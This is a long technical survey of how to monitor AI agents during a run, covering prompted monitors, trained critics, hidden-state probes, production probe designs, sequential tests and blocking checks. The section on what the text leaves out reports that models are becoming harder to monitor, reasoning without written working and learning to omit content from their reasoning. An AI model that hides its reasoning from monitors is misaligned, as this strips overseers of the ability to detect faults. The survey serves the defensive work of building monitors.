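| Monitoring model | With error types | Without | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.00% | 59.33% | 32.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.00% | 54.83% | 26.17 |
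| GPT-5.5 | 89.67% | 73.00% | 16.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.33% | 88.83% | 1.50 |

The large drops probably occur because several of the six types aren't errors in the ordinary sense. A digression about the history of the paper clip may be entirely true, and a fourth check of a correct sum is still correct. A model judging "logical correctness" could reasonably let both through unless the prompt lists them as errors. The attack sets consist largely of such cases, along with misread problems, while most of the natural mistakes are bad inferences and miscalculations, which any reader would call errors. The list may therefore help less on natural mistakes than these figures suggest. But a monitor for loops and drift has to catch failures that the word "error" doesn't cover, so its prompt should name them.

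The comparison doesn't test the rest of the prompt, because both versions cast the model as an expert verifier, require a quotation and allow guesses. Wang and colleagues believe that the expert role makes the model less lenient, but they did not test the prompt without it. They also don't report false alarms for the shorter prompt, and a longer list of faults could in principle lead a monitor to flag more healthy work.

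The open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came within two points of the best result and was the best at naming the type of error, at 90.50% against 87.33% for Gemini-3-Flash. Builders can therefore run a capable text-reading monitor themselves, without a commercial API. The false alarm rates above are for Gemini-3-Flash, however, so a builder who uses a different model would need to measure them again.

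### A prompted model or a trained critic

A builder can train a small model solely to detect trouble instead of prompting a general one. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this for OpenHands, the coding platform with the rule-based stuck detector, in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026). They argue that a general model is too slow and expensive to evaluate agents during a run. The critic they released has 4 billion parameters.

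The researchers started with 151,837 segments of real use, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it is finished. Their best measure of success was code survival, the share of the lines an agent wrote in a segment that remain in the final merged code, but they could compute it for only 4% of the segments. To learn from the other 96%, they had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label every segment for 24 features, and trained the critic to predict both the features and success.

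Thirteen of the features describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user, ignoring instructions, repeating failed actions, skipping tests, leaving work incomplete, doing more than the user asked, and taking risky actions without permission. For a coding agent, this list is a better starting point than the six reasoning errors, and a builder can paste it into a prompt without training anything.

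There is some evidence that the features matter. On two software benchmarks, attempts with an incomplete implementation, or too little testing, debugging or analysis, succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than attempts without that fault. In real use the links were weaker and noisier. The clearest was that, as one would expect, code survival was 13 points lower when the user later asked the agent to remove or revert something.

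The critic's labels avoid part of the problem with Khan and Khan's probe. The critic learns to predict features from o3's labels, so it has the limits of any copy of a judge, but it learns to predict success from whether developers kept the code. Code survival is an imperfect measure, because people also delete good code when their plans change, though o3 can't inflate it.

Training on real outcomes turned out to be essential. Critics that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real-world outcomes, no better than guessing. The maths-trained process reward model in the previous comparison had a similar weakness. It wrongly flagged about 4% of correct mathematics solutions but 41% of correct reasoning chains on BIG-Bench Mistake. A trained critic can fail badly on work that doesn't resemble its training data, and its scores in the original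 setting don't predict this.

The critic trained on real outcomes and the feature labels helped choose among finished attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of an agent's eight attempts at a task from the benchmark SWE-bench beat a random pick by 15.9 points, counting only tasks where the choice could matter. Using the score to decide when to stop making attempts gained 17.7 points, with 83% fewer attempts.

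The critic was trained on finished segments, so watching a run in progress is a different task. Nine of its 24 features concern the user's next message, which doesn't exist while the agent is working. A builder could give it the first 12 steps of a 40-step run, but half-finished work lacks tests and complete code, and the critic may score it lower for that. One critic with only 0.6 billion parameters has an AUROC of 0.936, so small size is not in itself the obstacle, but that score doesn't show whether acting on the critic's alarms would help.

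For most builders, the prompted model is the sensible place to start because it needs no training data, gives a reason with each alarm, and can be told what to look for by editing a list. A critic becomes attractive when the monitor runs so often that it becomes too expensive, and when the builder has thousands of runs with known outcomes from the agent's actual work. The later switch is much easier if the builder logs the prompted monitor's verdicts alongside those outcomes from the beginning.

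### Long runs and shared models

An agent may work for hundreds of steps, and the test of the Reasoning Safety Monitor provides little evidence about runs of that length. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy by chain length, and although some of their corrupted chains are very long, the trouble in them starts early. In a live test on one small model, chains that an attack had sent into a loop ran to about 8,192 tokens without the monitor, and the monitor stopped them after an average of 52. Finding a fault in the first few lines is a very different task from noticing at step 180 that the agent dropped one of the user's conditions at step 20.

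False alarms also accumulate over a longer run. If a trajectory has ten times as many steps as the chains in the test, and the monitor errs independently and at the same rate on each step, the rate of 2.07% per chain becomes 19% per trajectory, and 5.75% becomes 45%. Clustered errors would lower these figures, while a monitor that becomes less accurate as the history grows would raise them. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a test, but a builder can get a usable estimate by running the monitor over a few dozen old trajectories that ended well and counting how many it would have interrupted.

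One advantage of longer reasoning is that it gives the monitor more evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor.

There is also little evidence on monitors that use the same model as the agent. Running the monitor in a separate call avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but the monitor can still miss the same errors as the agent. SelfCheck, for example, looks for errors by having a model solve each step again. Wang and colleagues observe that the second attempt often contains the same mistake as the first, so the two agree and the check misses the error.

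Their main results show no clear penalty for related models, however. Older Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote many of the test chains. Of the newer models from those families, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was among the best monitors and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the worst. Neither model wrote the chains itself, and the two differ in too many other ways to show whether being related to the writer makes a monitor worse. Using a monitor from a different family is an easy precaution and a reasonable default, as long as that model is about as capable.

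Training can also make a monitor depend on the agent's model. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that critics trained only on success or failure could overfit to the agent's model, so that their scores no longer helped when another model replaced it. Training on the 24 features as well made the critic more robust. Anyone who replaces the agent's model should therefore recheck the monitor, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

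### What the text leaves out

A text-reading monitor can read only what the agent writes down, and some services don't pass all of that on. Wang and colleagues exclude services that return only a summary of the reasoning or the final answer, and give OpenAI's o1 as an example. With such a service, the builder's monitor has the summary, the agent's actions and their results. Losing the full reasoning is a real drawback, since OpenAI found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone.

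Even a model's complete reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties behind monitorability are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

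One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models tested the same way managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, the more it can work out without visible reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Since developers want better prediction for its own sake, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*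 (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link between prediction and hidden reasoning, and urges all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

A second worry is that models may learn to control what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that further training after the first stage made them worse. By November, it had found that they can get better through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, or through training on text that other models wrote. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

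These trends affect the monitors discussed here more for some failures than for others. A monitor can still detect looping and drift from the agent's actions, because a looping agent runs the same test repeatedly and a drifting agent opens files unrelated to the task. Written reasoning matters more for detecting confident errors. If the agent in the clip problem writes only "24", the monitor has no faulty inference to quote and has to solve the problem itself. When the output is code, a supervisor that runs it can do better than any monitor that only reads it.

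Capable models that skip their working could also set off false alarms. The paper on the Reasoning Safety Monitor defines a premature conclusion as an answer without supporting steps, whether or not the answer is right. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra would make this error each time it solved a competition problem without writing out the steps. The monitor's prompt uses a narrower definition, under which an unsupported final answer counts only if it is wrong. A builder should keep the narrower wording, although it makes the monitor's task harder because the monitor must determine whether the answer is wrong.

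The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its eventual output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdicts, so the training avoids teaching the model to write whatever the monitor approves. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Only someone who can train the model can add this stage, so a builder who uses the agent's model through an API cannot.

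## Detecting trouble from the agent's hidden states

A language model computes hidden states for every token, whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so a probe can use information that never appears in the text. Running a probe also takes very little compute. Khan and Khan's second detector was a probe, and several larger studies from 2026 show more clearly what probes can do. Many report high scores, but some of those scores may show only that the probe can detect hard tasks, which doesn't help much when a monitor has to detect trouble in a particular run.

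### Making a probe

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes all the steps for building a probe for agents that act in an environment. Other probes are built in much the same way.

1. Collect trajectories. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each of three small models in each of two environments, a crafting game and a simulated online shop.
2. Label them. Their label was whether the run eventually failed. A probe for looping or drift needs a label for each step instead.
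3. Save the hidden states at several layers, either during the run or by feeding the logged text back through the model afterwards.
4. Pool over tokens. A step contains many tokens, each with its own vector, and the probe needs one vector per step. The usual choices are the average, the maximum in each position, or simply the last token, which Ruan and colleagues used.
5. Fit a logistic regression, after rescaling the numbers in the vectors so that they have a similar spread.
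6. Pick the layer that does best on held-out data. All runs of one task should stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by remembering the task.
7. Set the threshold on further runs, according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

The finished probe is a single formula:

P(bad) = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the pooled vector, *w* holds the learned weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

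Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose training produced *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1, and a step has two tokens with vectors (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.0, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6). The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.8, adding *b* gives 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) gives a probability of 0.69. Another step with the average (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) has a weighted sum of −0.3. Adding *b* gives −1.3, for a probability of 0.21. With a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags only the first step.

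The 0.69 may overstate the chance of trouble if the probe was trained on equal numbers of good and bad cases. Builders often balance the data this way, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does, because otherwise the probe can do well by calling almost everything good. If only 2% of steps are bad in real use, 0.69 from such a probe means a chance of about 4%. This doesn't affect the ranking of steps, but it is a reason to set the threshold on realistic data.

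Checking the threshold also takes many healthy runs. By the formula Ruan and colleagues use, a builder who sees no false alarms in 59 fresh healthy runs can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate per trajectory is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a false alarm.

### What a probe needs and what it can't supply

The agent's model has already computed the hidden states, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

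The builder needs access to the model's internals. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can export the hidden states of chosen layers. When Ruan and colleagues described this in July 2026, it involved writing the states to shared storage and switching off one of vLLM's optimisations. They did not measure the effect on waiting time, so although the monitor adds little computation, it may still slow the whole system.

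If the agent runs behind an API, a builder can still feed its text to a small open model and put a probe on that model's hidden states, much as Li and colleagues did to grade answers. This requires an extra pass through the small model, and the probe can't detect anything the agent didn't write down.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights apply to particular positions in that model's vectors, and the same positions mean something else in another model, even if the vectors have the same length. Replacing the agent's model therefore requires collecting hidden states again and training a new probe, whereas a prompted monitor only needs rechecking. New kinds of task can require retraining too. Ruan and colleagues advise updating the probe and its thresholds with labelled data when the tasks change, and say the best layer may also change.

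A probe that only outputs an alarm doesn't explain the problem or give the agent a hint, even if the alarm is always right. A probe can also have an output for the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds one that picks from ten failure modes. A builder could similarly train outputs for looping, drifting and being stuck, and attach a fixed hint to each. But in the invented date-format trajectory, the agent needs to know that the program never reads the settings file, and no probe could provide that hint. A language model would have to read the trajectory and write it.

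### Following the score over time

A probe can produce a new score at every token, so a monitor can use the whole sequence of scores instead of a single score. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered prompts without tools. While a model was still reasoning, the probe had to predict whether its final response would be harmful or, in separate tests, whether its answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong.

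The harmful-response tests used four public safety datasets, WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and an automatic classifier labelled the models' responses. The probe was a little more complex than a logistic regression, with a small neural network for each of several layers and a final stage that learned how to combine their outputs, so nobody had to pick a single layer.

Pooling made the probes much better. Averaged over all models and kinds of training data, the AUROC on WildGuardMix was 0.72 for probes that read only the last token, 0.91 with average pooling and 0.93 with maximum pooling. The last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a single reading depended heavily on which token it came from. Three language models that judged the same reasoning as text averaged between 0.77 and 0.82, but unlike the probes, they had not been trained on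 this kind of data.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoided having to generate and label reasoning for training by pasting already labelled texts into a fixed prompt that asked whether the texts were harmful. With maximum pooling, probes trained this way had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for probes trained on the models' own reasoning. A builder could try the same with old trajectories that contain known loops, though the study provides no evidence that it would work as well.

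To follow the score over time, they summarised its curve with features such as its average, trend, fluctuation and final level, and trained a second classifier on these. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the single reading scored below 0.70, this added 0.217 to the AUROC on average. The gain was much smaller where the single reading already worked. The table averages their results for probes trained on WildGuardMix:

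| Test data | Models | Single reading | Curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Curve classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Five Llama and Qwen models | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| WildGuardMix | Two Gemma models | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Aegis | Five Llama and Qwen models | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Aegis | Two Gemma models | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

For the Llama and Qwen models, the curve added about 0.01 on familiar data and 0.05 on new data. Labels from the new data added another 0.07. On Aegis, the Gemma probes had ranked harmful cases below harmless ones, so reversing their scores would have given 0.62. Correcting such reversed rankings probably accounts for part of the average gain of 0.217. Following the score therefore helps when a probe transfers poorly, but adds little when it transfers well.

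Detecting wrong answers in mathematics is closer to what an agent monitor has to do, and the probes did worse at it. Single readings scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on one set of problems and between 0.31 and 0.76 on another. Using the curve added 0.06 on problems from a new topic in the same collection, but added nothing for the Llama and Qwen models on problems from a different collection. The useful features also differed completely. The level at which the probe's score settled mattered most for harmful responses, while the amount it fluctuated mattered most for wrong answers, so a rule that works for one kind of trouble may not work for another.

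### Predicting a loop before it starts

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler way to follow a score, a running sum, to predict verbatim loops in reasoning models. The team first trained a linear classifier on hidden states averaged over each sentence, which distinguished looping sentences from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. Verbatim loops are easy to detect because the model's hidden states become almost identical from one repetition to the next. The harder test was whether the score rose earlier, while the model was repeating the same ideas in different words.

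For each sentence *i*, let *x* be the classifier's score before the sigmoid and *r* the average score in healthy runs. The running sum is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

Suppose *x* − *r* is 3, −4, 2, 2 and 1 in five successive sentences. The running sum, which can't fall below zero, is then 3, 0, 2, 4 and 5. The low score in the second sentence cancels the high one before it, and the three moderate scores that follow add up to 5. Duan and colleagues raised an alarm only if the sum stayed above a threshold for several sentences.

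On eight models, the method caught 64–76% of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the verbatim repetition began. It also flagged 24–34% of healthy trajectories. Without the requirement that the sum stay high, it caught slightly more loops but flagged 40–62% of healthy trajectories.

These false alarm rates are too high for halting runs. If 4% of 1,000 runs loop, and the method catches 74% of those and flags 30% of healthy runs, it would raise about 30 correct alarms and 288 false ones. A rule that compares text would catch the same loops soon after the text began repeating verbatim, so an early warning saves about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens per loop. The tests also used greedy decoding, which makes loops more common, and puzzles chosen because they cause loops. The signal might still be good enough to decide when to run a more accurate monitor.

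### Failing runs or hard tasks

Much of the work on agents tries to predict whether a run will fail. Ruan and colleagues report that their probes reached AUROCs of up to 0.86 after the first round and above 0.92 later. The probes consistently did better than a classifier that used only visible signs such as error messages and the agent's confidence in its tokens.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how such scores can mislead. In one of its examples, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each and solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task a risk of 0.1, and every attempt at the harder task a risk of 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it does no better than chance at distinguishing failed from successful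 attempts at the same task, because its scores reflect only the task's difficulty.

They then tested real probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. After 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, the probes' average AUROC within the same task was about 0.51 for both models. For one of them, the data were precise enough to rule out 0.55 or more. The hidden states revealed very little this early about whether an attempt would succeed, although they did contain other information. The probes could identify the agent's code repository almost perfectly, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which produced the trajectories, found that the same models' hidden states represent both past and future edits to the program.

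Pure reasoning shows the same pattern. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within the same problem. A measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning scored 0.873. Difficulty may also explain why Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their forecasts of mathematical errors were almost at their best after the first 5% of the reasoning. They suggest that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately, but a probe that recognised hard problems would produce the same result.

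Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on one side of the split, but a probe can still detect that an unfamiliar task looks hard. Their scores compare runs across tasks, so they don't show how much of the signal comes from the run itself. Their aim was to save tokens by ending attempts that would probably fail, and a probe that only detects hard tasks can do that, but it can't identify which of two attempts at the same task needs help.

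The signal gets stronger later in a run. Using visible behaviour instead of hidden states, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the AUROC within the same task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that measures of an agent's uncertainty clearly separate failures from successes only near the end. Weaker agents are also easier to predict. Across 17 models, the score within the same task was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The agents in *Doomed from the Start* had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so their failures may really have been easier to predict.

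These results are about predicting a run's eventual outcome. Detecting that an agent is looping now should be easier, because the evidence is already in the run. But a loop detector can also score well by recognising the task rather than the looping. This could happen with Khan and Khan's data if most of the degraded steps came from the Liar Paradox. Running each task several times and comparing only good and bad runs of the same task would prevent this.

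### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes built for real products. Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harmful content can often be recognised from a short passage, whereas a loop only shows up across several steps and a confident error may take real work to spot. The accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to agent monitors, but some of the engineering does.

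Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, with harmless examples averaging over 900,000 tokens. The table shows four of the probe designs. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
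| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention, best window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The average fails because it dilutes the signal. If one token scores 6 and 99 others score −2, the average is −1.92, which the sigmoid turns into 0.13. The maximum is still 6, but the more tokens there are, the more likely it is that a harmless one scores high by accident. Taking the highest average over short windows mostly avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost. Averaging can also fail on shorter texts. In a test in *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026), a probe on one averaged vector detected personal information hidden in texts of up to 2,048 tokens with 72% accuracy, while two probes that could pick out individual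 positions reached 100%.

An agent monitor can avoid much of the dilution by pooling over only the newest step instead of the whole trajectory. The hidden states may still change as the context grows, so the training data should include both early and late steps.

Google's closest test of drift used conversations that began innocently and gradually turned into attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which used ten-token windows, missed 26% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, missed 14%. But Gemini also raised more false alarms, flagging 20% of similar conversations that stayed harmless, compared with 11% for the probe.

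The training method for Anthropic's probe can help when a single label covers a whole run. If a run fails at step 30, the label "failed" also covers 29 steps that may have been fine, and ordinary training teaches the probe to flag them too. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, so low scores on a harmless beginning added little to the training penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Both changes improved detection, as did reading every layer instead of a few.

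### Screening with a probe, then asking a language model

Both companies combine a probe with a language model. In Anthropic's system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a small Claude model trained for the purpose also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system flags it. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the probe and the model tend to make different mistakes. When Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

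Google's version has two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total. For an agent monitor, a single threshold is probably better, because even the clearest cases of trouble need a reason and a hint, which only the language model can write.

Suppose 1,000 runs of 40 steps contain 800 bad steps and 39,200 healthy ones in total. A probe with a low threshold catches 90% of the bad steps and flags 5% of the healthy ones. It sends these 720 bad steps and 1,960 healthy ones, 6.7% of all steps, to a language model. The model recognises 92% of the bad steps it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones, raising about 662 correct alarms and 39 false ones. The same model judging every step would raise 736 correct alarms and 784 false ones.

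The false alarms fall so sharply because the example assumes that the two detectors err independently. In practice, the language model may well flag a healthy step that the probe has wrongly flagged, so a real system would have more than 39 false alarms. The loss of correct alarms is harder to avoid, since the language model never checks the 80 bad steps that the probe missed.

This setup works only if the probe does better than chance on the agent's actual work. A probe that flagged steps at random would send the language model only 6.7% of the bad steps, or about 54 of the 800, along with 6.7% of the healthy ones. A builder can check for this by also sending the language model a random sample of the steps that the probe classified as healthy and counting how many turn out to be bad.

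## When to check, and whether the agent waits

The word "parallel" conflates two separate choices: how often the monitor checks, and whether the agent waits for each verdict. A monitor could check every step and make the agent wait each time, or check every tenth step while the agent keeps working.

### What waiting costs and what it prevents

Suppose each step takes 20 seconds, 15 for the model to reason and choose an action and 5 for a tool to carry it out. A check takes 3 seconds and starts as soon as the agent has chosen its action.

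| Event | Agent waits (blocking check) | Agent carries on (simultaneous check) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses its first action, check starts | 15 s | 15 s |
| Action starts | 18 s | 15 s |
| Verdict arrives | 18 s | 18 s |
| First step ends | 23 s | 20 s |
| Fortieth step ends | 920 s | 800 s |

The blocking check makes the run 15% longer, but no action starts before its verdict. When the check runs at the same time as the action, the agent doesn't wait, and the verdict comes 3 seconds after the action starts, which is early enough to interrupt a long test run but too late to stop an email from being sent.

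The delay hardly matters when the monitor checks for loops and drift, because the evidence is in steps the agent has already finished. The monitor can start when a step ends, at 20 seconds, and return its verdict at 23. The agent won't choose its next action until 35 seconds, so if the monitor raises an alarm, only 3 seconds of the agent's reasoning are wasted.

This works because the check takes much less time than the step. If a check took 25 seconds and the monitor checked every step, one after another, it would fall 5 seconds further behind with each step. The verdict on step 40 would arrive 220 seconds after the step ended, by which time the agent could have taken 11 more steps. A builder can avoid the backlog by checking less often or by running several checks at once. Checking while the agent works also requires spare computing capacity. If the monitor and the agent share a processor,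 each check may slow the agent down even though the agent never waits for a verdict.

Whether the agent should wait depends mainly on whether it could undo the action. It should wait before it sends a message, makes a payment, changes a live system or deletes data that has no backup. It can proceed without waiting when it reads files, runs tests in an isolated copy or edits code under version control. If 2 of the 40 actions are irreversible, waiting only for those adds 6 seconds to the 800-second run.

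A tool that sends email is easy to classify, but a command line is harder because it can list a folder or wipe it. The program therefore has to examine each command, and it should treat any command it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

### Monitors that take turns with the agent

A monitor can run as a separate process and still make the agent wait. Khan and Khan's language-model version added about 11% to the running time, which suggests that the agent waited for it, although sharing a processor could have the same effect. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "real-time" supervisor that can rewrite a tool's output before the agent reads it, so the agent must wait. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) states that its supervisor pauses the agent during each review.

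Pausing the agent helps a supervisor that inspects files, because the agent can't change them during the inspection. But Naik and colleagues don't count the pauses against the agent's time limit, so their results don't show how well the agent would do under a real deadline. A builder who cares about speed should look for the total running time with and without the monitor, rather than rely on what the paper calls the design.

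OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has checks called guardrails that can either make the agent wait or run alongside it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, says that a guardrail on the user's input runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may have spent tokens or used tools by the time the guardrail stops it. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more.

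This setting is of limited use to a monitor because input guardrails check only the user's initial request, and only for the first agent in a chain. To check individual actions, a developer needs tool guardrails, which run before or after every call to a tool the developer has defined. A guardrail that runs before the call can allow it, skip it and send the agent a message, or halt the run.

Tool guardrails don't cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches, which can take some of the riskiest actions. OpenAI suggests requiring human approval before actions such as shell commands. The program can save the paused run and resume it when someone answers. For security work, OpenAI also advises blocking the action if the review times out or is unavailable. Any blocking monitor needs a rule for what happens when it fails to respond, since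 a crash could otherwise freeze the agent or let it continue unchecked without warning.

### How false alarms add up

If the false alarm rate per check is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, checking every step of a healthy 50-step run has a 64% chance of interrupting the agent at least once. Checking every second step lowers that chance to 40%, and checking every tenth step lowers it to 10%. To check every step and keep the chance at 5%, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

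In practice, a monitor's errors cluster in odd-looking runs, because successive checks read much of the same history, usually with the same model and prompt. Suppose 4% of healthy runs look odd, and the monitor flags these at half of its checks and never flags the other healthy runs. Its false-alarm rate is 2% per check, but after 50 checks only about 4% of healthy runs have had a false alarm. A monitor that raised exactly one false alarm in every healthy run of 50 checks would have the same rate per check. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to the share of healthy runs that get a false alarm.

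### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

The standard statistical answer to this problem is a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the data keep coming. An ordinary significance test assumes that the amount of data is fixed in advance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that recomputing such a test as data arrive and stopping when the result looks significant risks too many false positives.

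Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to agents. Their method takes the scores that a judge or any other detector gives to successive steps. It then compares how likely those scores are in failing and in successful runs:

*M*ₜ = P(scores up to step *t* | the run fails) / P(scores up to step *t* | the run succeeds)

The method raises an alarm when *M* passes a threshold. In an invented example, a judge labels each step good or bad, and it labels 40% of steps bad in failing runs and 10% in successful ones, independently from step to step. *M* starts at 1. A bad label multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a good label by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The labels bad, good, bad, bad therefore take *M* to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7.

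In a successful run, *M* stays the same on average from one step to the next, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. Ville's inequality implies that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A threshold of 20 therefore causes false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they are.

In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, and the scores depend on one another. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate *M* by training a logistic regression for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Because these estimates contain errors, a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees the limit. They instead take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest *M* each reached, and set the threshold above nearly all of these maxima, with a margin for chance. This accounts for repeated checks, because a run sets off an alarm only if its highest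 *M* passes the threshold.

With their formula and test settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, and a 10% limit 49. They found that a few hundred runs in total were enough for the whole method to work well.

They tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The table gives their results on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with the limit on false alarms set at 40%:

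| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Threshold from each run's worst judge score | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated *M*, with a variant of the Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Judge's own probability of success below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |

A 40% limit on false alarms is far too loose for most monitors, but the comparison is still useful. Using the judge's stated probabilities without adjustment led to false alarms in 60% of successful runs. Any builder could use the method in the second row, which needs only the worst score from each of a set of successful runs. It stayed well within the limit but caught fewer than half as many failures as the full method.

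A monitor can stay within its limit on false alarms and still raise alarms that are of little use. On the MATH benchmark, Sadhuka and colleagues ended flagged runs early and kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy.

The guarantee also applies only to runs that resemble those used to set the threshold, so a new model or new tasks require a new threshold. It covers only the first alarm, because once the monitor intervenes, the run no longer resembles one without interventions.

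Failures that begin late in a run also take longer to detect. In the invented example, ten good labels in a row reduce *M* to 0.017, and it then takes six bad labels in a row to pass 20, compared with three at the start of a run. The trained version may partly correct for this if its training data include late failures. The running sum that Duan and colleagues used to predict loops avoids the problem because it can't fall below zero, but this also makes false alarms more and more likely as a healthy run goes on.

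### ADAPRA: pausing for a full review

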